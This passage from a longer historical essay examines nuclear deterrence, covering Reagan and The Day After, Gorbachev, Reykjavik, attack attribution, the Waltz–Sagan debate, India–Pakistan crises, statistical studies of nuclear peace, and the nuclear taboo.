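The fires are still the weakest step in the argument. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated a fire in 2018 and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so the smaller war between India and Pakistan would hardly affect the climate. Robock's group replied that Reisner's team had chosen a suburban area with little to burn and stopped the simulation too early. The US National Academies reviewed the science for Congress in 2025 and found large gaps at nearly every step, from how much fuel a modern city contains to how people would respond to shortages. A United Nations panel plans to report in 2027.

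A leader deciding whether to attack could therefore not know whether nuclear winter would follow. A nuclear winter would also make a bunker less useful, since the survivors would come out to years of failed harvests. But leaders would have the first claim on the remaining food, so the threat to their power would be more certain than the threat to their lives.

### Reagan and *The Day After*

Ronald Reagan saw *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, six weeks before the public did.

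| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October 1983 | Reagan watches the film at Camp David. |
| 30 October | Sagan describes nuclear winter in *Parade*, a mass-circulation magazine. |
| Early November | NATO holds the Able Archer exercise. |
| 18 November | Reagan's diary records a briefing on the nuclear war plan. |
| 20 November | About 100 million Americans watch the film on ABC. |
| 23 November | The Soviet Union walks out of missile talks as American missiles arrive in West Germany. |
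| 16 January 1984 | Reagan makes a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. |

In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, Reagan called the film "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". He thus took the film as support for the policy he already had.

Reagan and his staff responded to the film in much the same way. In a White House memo of 3 November titled *The Day After*, Hopkins (1983) called the film powerful and recommended ways to limit the damage or take advantage of it. On 18 November Reagan called the film "'anti-nuke' propaganda" and wrote that the administration would "take it over" and present it as a reason to keep doing what it was doing. George Shultz, secretary of state since 1982, was to appear on ABC straight after the broadcast.

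In the same entry, Reagan called the war-plan briefing "a most sobering experience". In his 1990 memoir, *An American Life*, he wrote that the events in the briefing resembled those in the film, and that people at the Pentagon who thought a nuclear war was winnable were crazy. These passages are good evidence that the film and the briefing reinforced each other in his mind.

Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons predated both. In December 1945 he planned to speak at an anti-nuclear rally in Hollywood, until his film studio objected. He visited the NORAD command centre in 1979 and was disturbed to learn that it could track a missile but not stop it. In March 1982, according to his aide Thomas Reed, he watched a map fill with red dots as an exercise simulated the destruction of the United States. The next month he said on the radio that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.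 In March 1983 he announced his missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete.

By January 1984, ten months after he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", Reagan's tone towards the Soviet government had changed. He called reducing the risk of war "priority number one" and imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, chatting with an American couple while they sheltered from the rain. The political scientist Beth Fischer attributes much of this change to the film, the briefing and Able Archer. An opinion piece in the Bangor Daily News (2013) emphasises the war scare, which persuaded Reagan that Soviet leaders might fear the West more than he had realised.

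The diary supports that explanation better than it supports the film's influence. On 18 November Reagan described the Soviet leaders as "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them it had no such intention. That was a reason to talk to them, and the October entry on the film contains no such reason. Reagan also had political reasons to talk. Up to a million people had marched against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982, and he faced an election in November 1984. Shultz had been pressing him to negotiate for more than a year, and Reagan said in the January speech that the American military build-up had made it safer to do so.

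The film also had little influence on the public. David Craig, who has written a history of it, told GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) that it shifted opinion only slightly because most Americans already favoured disarmament. But Craig credits it with reversing Reagan's policy. Its director, Nicholas Meyer, similarly says in JoBlo's *Did 1983’s The Day After prevent a nuclear war?* that it sent Reagan into a "tailspin" that ended in a missile treaty.

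In a 2010 interview, Meyer said the popular story that the White House had sent him a telegram about his film was a myth. The telegram supposedly came after a summit with the Soviet Union and told him that the film had played a part in it. Meyer said the words came from a friend's letter.

Reagan took nuclear winter seriously. In February 1985 he told the *New York Times* that a volcano had once caused snow in July, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do. A month later the Pentagon reported to Congress that nuclear winter was possible but was no reason to change American policy. The Pentagon also said that it strengthened the case for SDI and more accurate weapons.

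### Gorbachev and Chernobyl

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, gave nuclear winter more credit. In a 2000 interview, he said that Soviet and American models had shown how destructive it would be to all life on Earth, and that knowing this "was a great stimulus to us" to act. He also told the journalist David Hoffman that he had refused to press the button in a launch exercise.

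In April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across Europe. Gorbachev wrote twenty years later that the accident had made it much easier to imagine a nuclear bomb exploding, and that "one SS-18 rocket could contain a hundred Chernobyls." Danilevich said that after the accident the General Staff began for the first time to calculate what would happen if a war destroyed nuclear and chemical plants.

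Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, and in January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Both steps came before Chernobyl, so the accident can at most have strengthened his views. He also wanted to spend less on the armed forces and more on the failing economy, which grew worse when the price of oil, the main Soviet export, fell by about half in 1986.

Danilevich gave more credit to the weapons than to Gorbachev. By the 1980s, he said, a first strike might destroy 80 percent of an enemy's forces, but a tenth of those forces would be enough to destroy the attacker. Estimates of ecological damage also persuaded the General Staff that an all-out war would be "the death of civilization". The officers still looked for limited ways to use nuclear weapons, such as warning strikes, and they strongly opposed the concessions that Soviet negotiators made.

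### Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev arrived with proposals to halve long-range nuclear weapons and remove medium-range missiles from Europe. On the second afternoon, according to the American notes, Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied that they could do it.

Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree because of SDI. Gorbachev insisted that the United States keep SDI research in the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. Reagan had offered to share the finished system with the Soviet Union. A feature film about the summit, reviewed in the Arms Control Association's *The Brink of War*, dramatises Gorbachev's retort that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment.

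Fear of nuclear war led Reagan and Gorbachev to opposite positions on missile defence. Reagan wanted a shield because he did not trust deterrence to work forever, but his programme made the Soviets feel less safe. Gorbachev thought a shield could help the United States survive retaliation after striking first, which was also the objection to missile defences in the 1960s.

In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on medium-range missiles without a deal on SDI. Andrei Sakharov, whom he had just released from internal exile, had argued publicly that SDI would never work well enough to be worth holding up disarmament. Gorbachev had become less afraid of SDI, but there is no sign that he or Reagan had become more afraid of nuclear war since Reykjavik. The treaty they signed that December eliminated 2,692 missiles but only a few percent of the two countries' warheads.

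## Identifying the attacker as more states acquire nuclear weapons

Reagan and Gorbachev led the two countries that owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, so each knew who would be behind a nuclear attack on his country. A threat to retaliate deters only an attacker who expects the victim to identify them. Attribution, which means identifying an attacker quickly and confidently enough to hold them to account, gets harder as more states acquire nuclear weapons.

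A variant of the first-strike calculation shows how reliable attribution must be for a threat of retaliation to deter an attack. Suppose a government would gain *V* from a secret nuclear attack and lose *D* if the victim identified it and retaliated, which has probability *a*. The attack has a positive expected value only if *a* is below *V* / *D*. With *V* = 10 and *D* = 1,000, the government has to be more than 99 percent sure of escaping retaliation. A terrorist group has no cities to lose, so its *D* may be small, and even certain identification may not stop it.

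### Missiles, submarines and smuggled bombs

During the Cold War, it would have been clear who launched most nuclear attacks, because the satellites and radars that warned of a missile attack also showed where it came from. A missile from a silo in Siberia, for example, could only have been Soviet. When a missile is launched from a submarine, the same sensors show where in the ocean it came from but not whose submarine fired it, and at least six countries now have submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles. The sensors can't detect an attack with a bomb hidden in a ship or a truck, because there is no launch.

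Detecting an explosion does not establish who caused it. In September 1979, an American satellite recorded a double flash, typical of a nuclear explosion in the air, over the ocean south of Africa. A White House panel of scientists thought the flash was probably not from a nuclear test. Many later analysts think it was, and that the test was most likely Israeli, but no government has admitted responsibility.

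A mistake about the attacker could start a war between two countries that both wanted peace. Strategists call it a catalytic war when a third party provokes a war between two others, for example by making its own attack look like the work of one of them. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), Egypt bombs Washington and London with Soviet-built aircraft, and the West retaliates against the Soviet Union by mistake.

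Second-strike forces reduce this danger, because leaders who know their weapons would survive an attack can take time to investigate. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to tell each other immediately about unidentified objects detected by their warning systems.

### Nuclear forensics

After an explosion, scientists would collect the debris and measure its isotopes, the variants of each element. From these they can tell whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium. The mix of plutonium isotopes depends on how long the fuel stayed in a reactor. Decay products build up at a known rate, so scientists can use them to estimate when the material was last purified. American scientists used early versions of these methods in 1949, when a weather plane picked up radioactive debris five days after the first Soviet test. Truman announced the test almost three weeks later.

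In 1949 the Soviet Union was the only suspect. When there are several suspects, scientists need samples from each for comparison, and governments do not share samples of their weapons material. In 2005 American officials concluded that uranium found in Libya had come from North Korea, reportedly by ruling out other countries, because they had no North Korean sample. Other experts thought the uranium could have come from Pakistan.

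Even a perfect match would not show whether a government had given the material to terrorists or lost it to thieves. According to a review for the scholarly forum ISSF, the political scientist Graham Allison asked in 2008 whether leaders would guard their weapons better if they expected to be held responsible for stolen ones. Perhaps they would, but retaliating would mean killing a country's people because its guards had failed. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) cautions against relying heavily on forensics to threaten suppliers, because the prospects for deterrence are uncertain.

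Lieber and Press doubt that arsenals are as secure as most strategists think, but they are more optimistic about attribution and expect ordinary detective work to find the culprit. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?*, they examined more than 18,000 terrorist attacks between 1998 and 2008. Investigators traced 73 percent of the high-casualty attacks, which The Monkey Cage's *The Sham of All Fears* (2013) defines as those that killed at least 100 people. They traced 97 percent of the attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally.

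Lieber and Press think that once the terrorists were identified, their sponsor would be easy to identify too. Few countries sponsor terrorism, few groups have more than one sponsor, and by their account only Pakistan both sponsors terrorism and has nuclear weapons or the material for them. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* therefore concludes that giving a bomb to terrorists would be as suicidal as using it directly.

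These percentages may not carry over to a nuclear attack. Terrorists often claim responsibility for their attacks, but a group protecting a sponsor would keep quiet. Still, by the formula, even a small chance of exposure would deter a government that could lose its country, and 73 percent is far higher than that. The short list of suspects also makes it easier for anyone who wants to provoke a war to choose whom to frame.

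### Counting pairs

Every additional nuclear-armed state adds a possible war with each of the others. Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which means one pair for two states, ten for five and 36 for nine. Kristensen and Korda counted nine nuclear-armed states in January 2026: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The list has not changed since North Korea's first test in 2006.

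Few of the 36 pairs are hostile. Four that clearly are hostile are the United States with each of Russia, China and North Korea, and India with Pakistan. If each of these four pairs had a 0.5 percent yearly risk of nuclear war, the chance of at least one war would be about 2 percent a year (1 − 0.995^4). Over 50 years it would be 63 percent, compared with 22 percent for a single pair.

This assumes the pairs are independent, so that what happens in one does not affect the risk in another. If all four pairs always went to war in the same year, the yearly chance of any war would be only 0.5 percent, but there would be four wars at once. One crisis could also set off another. For example, North Korea might see an opportunity or a threat in an American war with China over Taiwan. If crises spread in this way, the total risk would exceed 2 percent.

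### Three-power deterrence

Two rivals can agree to have equal forces. With three, each may want as many weapons as the other two combined, in case those two act together, but all three cannot achieve this at once. If the United States matched Russia and China combined, and Russia matched the United States and China combined, China would have to have no weapons.

China's arsenal is growing faster than any other, according to TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise*, although the United States and Russia still own about 83 percent of the world's warheads. How much China's growth affects the number of weapons a rival needs depends on what those weapons are for. By McNamara's standard of assured destruction, about 400 one-megaton explosions would be enough to deter one enemy, so 800 would be ample for two. Counterforce, which targets the enemy's own weapons, has no such limit, because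 each of the more than 300 missile silos that China has recently built is another target.

Sood (2026), a former Indian diplomat, describes a chain of loosely linked pairs of rivals in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*. China is preoccupied with the United States, India arms against both China and Pakistan, and Pakistan arms against India. Sood adds that the United States has long acknowledged mutual vulnerability with Russia but never with China. Chinese leaders therefore have more reason to fear that an American first strike might disarm them. If they respond by building more warheads, India may want more too, and then Pakistan.

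North Korea adds to this problem. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, mainly to stop a small North Korean attack, but they might also stop some of the Chinese missiles that survived a first strike. Attribution would also be harder in a war. American land-based missiles aimed at North Korea would fly over Russia, where radar operators would have minutes to decide whether their own country was the target.

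A 2022 North Korean law requires an immediate, automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command. The threat should discourage anyone from trying to kill Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, but it also means a false report of his death could start a war.

### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

The number of pairs is a poor guide to the overall danger if new nuclear states change how dangerous each pair is. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued in 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons would make the world more peaceful. Leaders have often started conventional wars because they expected a quick victory, as several did in 1914. Waltz thought that with nuclear weapons, anyone can see that losing even a few cities would outweigh the gains. He also thought a small arsenal was enough to deter an attack, since the attacker can't be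 sure of destroying all of it.

Waltz applied the argument from self-interest to every country that gets the bomb. He did not think leaders had to be wise or kind for deterrence to work, because even a brutal dictator wants to stay alive and in power and would avoid a war that threatened both.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied accidents in American nuclear forces, debated Waltz in their 1995 book. Sagan replied that military organisations, not nations, look after the weapons. Officers tend to prefer offensive plans and to see war as inevitable. Without firm civilian control, they may want to attack a rival before it can build its own arsenal. Military routines can also reveal forces that are supposed to be hidden. In 1962 Soviet crews laid out their missile sites in Cuba in the pattern they used at home, which helped American analysts recognise them.

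Sagan also expected poorer countries to build less safe weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found an Iraqi bomb design so unstable that one inspector said he wouldn't want to be nearby if the bomb fell off a desk.

A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative supports Sagan's view of the period before a country has the bomb. A state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to building one. Israel and the United States, for example, bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The risk drops sharply once the state has the weapon, as Waltz would expect, but not below the risk for states that never sought one. The bomb therefore seems mostly to remove a danger that the attempt to build it created.

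### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan are a hard test for both men, because they share a border and have fought over Kashmir since 1947. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The Line of Control in the table is the de facto border in Kashmir.

| Clash | What India struck | What Pakistan struck | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, May–July 1999 | Mountain positions that Pakistani troops had seized on India's side of the Line of Control | Indian troops and the main road below the positions | India retook many positions, and Pakistan withdrew from the rest under American pressure |
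| Balakot, February 2019 | An alleged terrorist camp inside Pakistan | Open ground near Indian military sites, and an Indian jet whose pilot it captured | Pakistan released the pilot |
| 7–10 May 2025 | Nine alleged terrorist sites, then air defences and air bases | Indian aircraft, then towns and bases with drones and short-range missiles | A ceasefire that the United States helped to arrange |

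The Kargil war killed more than 1,000 people, but India kept its troops and aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control, even though this made the fighting harder. Scholars disagree about why. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, compare two explanations. Paul Kapur cites the Indian army chief, V. P. Malik, who said that political leaders wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly replies that a government facing an election and an angry public would not have held back for foreign opinion, so the main reason must have been Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence isn't enough to decide between them, whereas Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, finds the nuclear explanation the most convincing.

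Pakistan's part in the war is harder for Waltz to explain. The army was carrying out the operation while the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, was hosting his Indian counterpart for peace talks in Lahore. Sharif later said that the army had not told him the full plan. Bruce Riedel, an adviser to President Bill Clinton, recalled that when Clinton asked Sharif in July 1999 whether he knew his army was preparing nuclear missiles, Sharif seemed taken aback. Pakistani officials have denied any such preparations. An army that leads its government into a war fits Sagan's theory well. *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, argues that the bomb did not encourage the operation. Even if that is right, the bomb did not prevent the operation.

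In later crises, fear of nuclear war restrained states largely by prompting the United States to intervene. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India mobilised nearly 800,000 troops. Pakistan's senior nuclear official said that his country might use nuclear weapons if India seized much of its territory, destroyed much of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilised it politically. In May 2002 Pakistan tested three nuclear-capable missiles within four days. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, describe such signals as aimed mainly at the United States, which needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and pressed both sides to step back. India never attacked. The Americans who intervened were in much less danger than the Indians and Pakistanis, so self-preservation was not their main motive.

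In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed at least 40 Indian paramilitaries in Kashmir, and India bombed what it called a terrorist camp near Balakot, Pakistan. India said the strike killed more than 350 people, but satellite images showed little damage. By the Pakistani account, Pakistan's air force responded by picking Indian military targets and deliberately missing them by about 500 yards. India then prepared to fire missiles, and Pakistan announced that it would free an Indian pilot it had captured. Yusuf and Zeb call the release a peace gesture, but an Indian diplomat they quote says the missile threat forced it. Yusuf later served as Pakistan's national security adviser, so his account is partly an insider's. He and Zeb say Pakistani leaders saw no real sign that India was fitting nuclear warheads, so nuclear fear is at most part of the explanation.

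The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 began with a dispute over attribution. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 tourists at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. Christopher Clary, in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), notes that India released little evidence tying Pakistan to the group it blamed, but most foreign governments accepted India's conclusion because of Pakistan's record. India attacked 15 days after the killings. A government may retaliate on much weaker evidence than laboratory scientists would want. That should worry states that sponsor terrorism, but it also means that a few gunmen could start a war neither government wanted.

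On the first night, India avoided military targets, and Pakistan shot down up to four Indian aircraft. Clary finds that Pakistan then sent waves of drones on two nights while publicly denying it, so Pakistanis saw India's replies as fresh aggression. In Yusuf and Zeb's account, India attacked for two more days before Pakistan launched its own operation. On the last night, India struck at least 11 sites. One was the Nur Khan air base, just over a mile from the organization that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations, according to BusinessWorld. Fewer than 200 people died in the four days.

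American officials started pressing for a ceasefire between India and Pakistan on 9 May because of "alarming intelligence" that they did not explain. On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan announced a meeting of its National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons. About three hours later, the defence minister said no meeting was scheduled. The BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* (2025) calls the announcement a calculated reminder of Pakistan's nuclear capability. Trump said his government had stopped a nuclear conflict, but Perkovich cites Indian and Pakistani analysts who conclude that neither side made a nuclear threat or thought the other had.

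BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) draws on the idea that such crises end through "mutual confidence". On this view, each government trusts the other not to force it into humiliation or nuclear war, and a shared fear of nuclear war supports that trust. This may be right, but American pressure and the damage further fighting would do also gave both governments reasons to stop.

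Neither India nor Pakistan has tried to conquer the other since 1998, and nuclear threats have become rarer, which fits Waltz's argument. But their conventional attacks have become larger and reached deeper into each other's territory, so leaders may have learned how much they can do without starting a nuclear war. They could be wrong about the limit. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, the kind of mistake Sagan warned about. The missile carried no warhead, the countries were not in a crisis, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

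Both countries have traditionally had to take several steps before they could use a nuclear weapon, which gives them time to correct mistakes. India may be giving up some of that time by mounting warheads on missiles in peacetime. The Wire's *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime* reports the deployment, citing SIPRI's 2026 estimates.

### What the statistics show

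Political scientists have also studied the effect of nuclear weapons across all countries. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that war was far less likely between two states that both had nuclear weapons, but that those states took more risks in smaller disputes. When only one state had them, disputes and wars were both more likely. These findings seemed to support Waltz's view of major wars and the stability-instability paradox for smaller conflicts.

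In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller disputed earlier work implying that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Using different methods, they found no significant difference in wars or in smaller conflicts. Pairs with only one nuclear state had more low-level conflict, apparently because a country's interests expand once it has the bomb.

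A regression can produce an estimate like 2.7 million when one group in the data contains no wars, because it then estimates that group's odds of war as close to zero. Bailo and Goldsmith's figures for 1954 to 2010 show that the group is also small. A pair-year is one pair of countries observed for one year.

| Nuclear-armed states in the pair | Pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
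| None | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Two | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

By the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, the 1,115 pair-years contain one war, Kargil. That is a rate of 0.09 percent a year across all nuclear pairs, but nearly 5 percent across the 21 years in which India and Pakistan are a nuclear pair in the data. Even if there had been no war, the true rate could be as high as about 0.27 percent a year at the 95 percent confidence level. Ordinary pairs of countries go to war much less often than that, since most are far apart and have nothing to fight about.

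Countries with dangerous enemies are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so the higher conflict score of nuclear pairs does not prove that the weapons cause conflict. Bell and Miller controlled for earlier conflict, which Rauchhaus did not. But Bailo and Goldsmith object that both studies still include countries that were never likely to fight or to build nuclear weapons. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no conflict.

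They instead build an artificial comparison for each rivalry by blending other pairs of countries until the blend resembles the rivalry before it became nuclear. They then compare the two after the rivalry became nuclear. They tried this for India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. The paradox predicts that conflict will rise, but it rose in only one of the three cases. The method avoids irrelevant comparisons, but three cases are too few for a general rule.

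Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, studied international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states were more restrained in using violence, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* reanalysed Bell and Miller's data and found weak evidence that nuclear weapons make their owners more aggressive, and strong evidence that other states are less likely to start military disputes with them.

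The results also depend on how conflict is defined. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) added indirect conflict to the data and found it significantly more likely between two nuclear-armed states. If they are right, some of what earlier studies counted as restraint was a shift to fighting through proxies, which also makes it harder to identify the government responsible.

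## Other explanations for the non-use of nuclear weapons

Since 1945, no leader who could expect nuclear retaliation has used a nuclear weapon. We can assess how much of that restraint came from fear of retaliation by comparing these leaders with others whose enemies could not strike back with nuclear weapons. If that fear was the main restraint, leaders with little reason for it should have used nuclear weapons more often.

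Truman used nuclear weapons in 1945, against a country that had none. No leader in either group has used them since. The table lists the main occasions after 1945 when leaders in little danger of nuclear retaliation had some reason to consider a nuclear attack.

| Conflict | Who favoured or explored nuclear use | Who refused or let it drop | Risk of nuclear retaliation at home |
|---|---|---|---|
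| Berlin blockade, 1948 | Defence officials, who wanted the armed forces to hold the bombs | Truman | None |
| Korea, 1950–51 | Douglas MacArthur, some weapons specialists | Truman | Very low |
| Korea, 1953 | Eisenhower, John Foster Dulles | Nobody, because China accepted a truce | Low |
| Dien Bien Phu, 1954 | Admiral Arthur Radford | Eisenhower | Low |
| Taiwan Strait, 1958 | Joint Chiefs of Staff | Eisenhower | Growing |
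| Vietnam, 1964–68 | Some commanders | Lyndon Johnson, McNamara | Only if the Soviet Union joined in |
| Vietnam, 1969 | Nixon's planners | Nixon | Only if the Soviet Union joined in |
| Israel against Egypt and Syria, 1973 | Moshe Dayan | Golda Meir | Only from the Soviet Union |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Military planners | George H. W. Bush | None from Iraq |

Britain's war over the Falklands and the Soviet war in Afghanistan bring the total to eleven. Eleven refusals in a row would have been very unlikely if the chance of use each time had been above about 24 percent. But the chance could have been 10 or 15 percent, so judging by the count alone, fear of retaliation may still have prevented nuclear attacks elsewhere. The leaders' recorded reasons are more informative than the count.

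### Truman, Eisenhower and Korea

Truman ordered a halt to atomic attacks the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman disliked the idea of killing "all those kids". In July 1948 Truman refused to move the bombs from civilian to military custody. David Lilienthal, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary that Truman said the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. The United States also had only about 50 bombs, which was a practical reason for caution.

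*The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) examines four wars in which American leaders did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. In the first, the war against Japan, almost nobody in government thought the bomb needed special justification. Incendiary raids had already destroyed whole cities, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed "as legitimate as any other" explosive weapon.

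Five years later, Chinese troops were driving the Americans back in Korea, and MacArthur, the American commander, called for nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb but could hardly reach the United States with one. The Joint Chiefs still advised against a nuclear attack. They did not want to use up a small stockpile they might need in Europe, they saw few good targets in Korea, and they feared that a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. A State Department official warned that the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Truman later recalled, "I could not bring myself to order the slaughter of 25,000,000," but he also said he could not order a third world war.

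The military reasons for not using the bomb in Korea may have been partly a cover for moral ones. Tannenwald observes that officers who wanted to use it tended to find suitable targets, while those who opposed it tended not to. But an exercise in the autumn of 1951 confirmed that it was hard to locate enemy troops quickly enough to bomb them.

Eisenhower came closer to using the bomb than Truman had. The National Security Council discussed nuclear weapons seven times in the spring of 1953. Eisenhower called them "simply another weapon in our arsenal" and agreed with Dulles, his secretary of state, that the administration had to destroy the "tabu" around them. Dulles admitted that world opinion ruled out using the bomb for the time being. The council still approved a plan in May for atomic attacks on China if the peace talks failed. As one general outlined it, mustard gas would drive Chinese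 soldiers out of their trenches and expose them to tactical atomic weapons. China accepted a truce within weeks.

Tannenwald may be right that the taboo bought time for this to happen, but a president with little to fear from retaliation had approved a plan for nuclear war, and China's decision made the plan unnecessary. No other case in the table is better evidence that leaders are less careful when their own country is safe.

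In 1954 Radford, who now chaired the Joint Chiefs, favoured air strikes, possibly nuclear ones, to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. Eisenhower would not act without support from Britain and Congress. His biographer Stephen Ambrose quoted him as saying that the United States could not use "those awful things" on Asians again, but Ambrose is a questionable source because he exaggerated how often he had interviewed Eisenhower.

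Eisenhower told reporters in March 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets, "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Three years later, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan, the Joint Chiefs planned nuclear strikes on Chinese air bases, but Eisenhower insisted that American forces start with conventional weapons. He may have become more careful because Soviet bombers could by then reach American cities. But he was also worried about public opinion. He told Dulles that year that two-thirds of the world and half of Americans opposed the administration's policy of relying on nuclear weapons.

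### Vietnam and later wars

The United States lost the Vietnam War without using a nuclear weapon. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear response had mattered "very little, if at all". Officials did fear that China would send troops, as it had in Korea, and that the United States might then feel forced to use nuclear weapons first. Some also worried about appearances. George Ball, a senior State Department official, told Johnson that people would accuse the United States of using nuclear weapons only against non-whites.

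Robert McNamara said that he had advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, and that both had agreed. In 1997 he insisted that world opinion had not influenced the decision, and that using the weapons had been neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable. Tannenwald finds his claim about world opinion implausible. McNamara also had a reputation to repair after Vietnam, so his recollections deserve some caution.

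Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist, met the same attitude in 1965 when he described some hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. The weapons would use a nuclear explosion only to propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives, and in one version the nuclear explosion would take place in the United States. The planners still unanimously rejected the idea. That version would have spared Vietnam any nuclear blast, so they were evidently objecting to a nuclear explosion in war rather than to the damage it would do to the target.

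There were also military reasons not to use nuclear weapons. In 1967 four scientists who advised the Pentagon concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would achieve little against scattered guerrillas. They added that if the enemy obtained such weapons from the Soviet Union or China, large American bases would be much better targets than the guerrillas were.

Nixon had fewer moral objections. In 1969 Henry Kissinger and a few associates drew up Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on mountain passes. A separate secret study examined nuclear strikes on the railway lines from China. Nixon dropped Duck Hook after huge anti-war protests that October. According to Nixon's aide H. R. Haldeman, Kissinger had lobbied for nuclear options, and Haldeman had opposed them mainly because Nixon might lose the 1972 election over them. Kissinger later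 denied that the government had ever considered nuclear use in a specific crisis. If Haldeman was right, self-interest helped restrain the White House, but the concern was Nixon's re-election rather than his survival.

In 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which already had nuclear weapons. According to a witness's account published decades later, on the second day of the war, when Israeli forces were in serious trouble, Defence Minister Dayan suggested preparing a nuclear demonstration and Prime Minister Meir refused. If the account is accurate, she refused when she had reason to fear for her country's survival, but there is little record of her reasons.

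Before the 1991 war with Iraq, President George H. W. Bush privately decided not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons, even if Iraqi forces used chemical weapons. A Pentagon official said that nuclear weapons "were not part of our mindset". Tannenwald thinks the desert was well suited to small nuclear weapons. But Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had planners study the question at the defence secretary's request, and they concluded that crippling a single dispersed division would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons.

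Countries without nuclear weapons seem to have expected restraint from states that had them. Paul (1995), in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation*, lists five wars or attacks that they started against nuclear-armed states: by China in Korea, by North Vietnam, by Egypt and Syria in 1973, by Argentina in 1982 and by Iraq in 1991.

### A taboo or a tradition

Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, not as their non-use. The taboo can restrain a leader in two ways. McNamara thought a nuclear attack would be wrong in itself. Eisenhower and Nixon apparently didn't, but they expected other people to punish them for ordering one.

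Tannenwald (2005) argues in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that the threat of Soviet retaliation cannot have created the nuclear taboo. She credits anti-nuclear campaigners, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons, which all pressed for limits while the American government resisted. The nuclear stalemate between the superpowers contributed only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had already emerged. This timing supports her account of how the taboo began, but fear of retaliation may still explain much of why it lasted.

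In *Taboo or tradition?*, the political scientist T. V. Paul (2010) describes the non-use of nuclear weapons as a tradition because he thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. A real taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, yet nuclear-armed states plan for nuclear use and have considered it in many crises. In his account, leaders hold back because a nuclear attack's effects are so horrible that launching one would badly damage their country's reputation. Governments could abandon the tradition if circumstances changed, and Paul saw the United States, Russia, Britain and France already widening the conditions under which they might use nuclear weapons.

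Paul's version better fits Eisenhower and Nixon, while Tannenwald's better fits McNamara and Cohen's audience. In Paul's account, leaders still act partly from self-interest, but they are protecting their country's standing and their own careers. This kind of restraint depends on other people being ready to punish leaders, so it could fail if an attack were popular or nobody knew who was responsible.

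### Whether anyone wanted a major war

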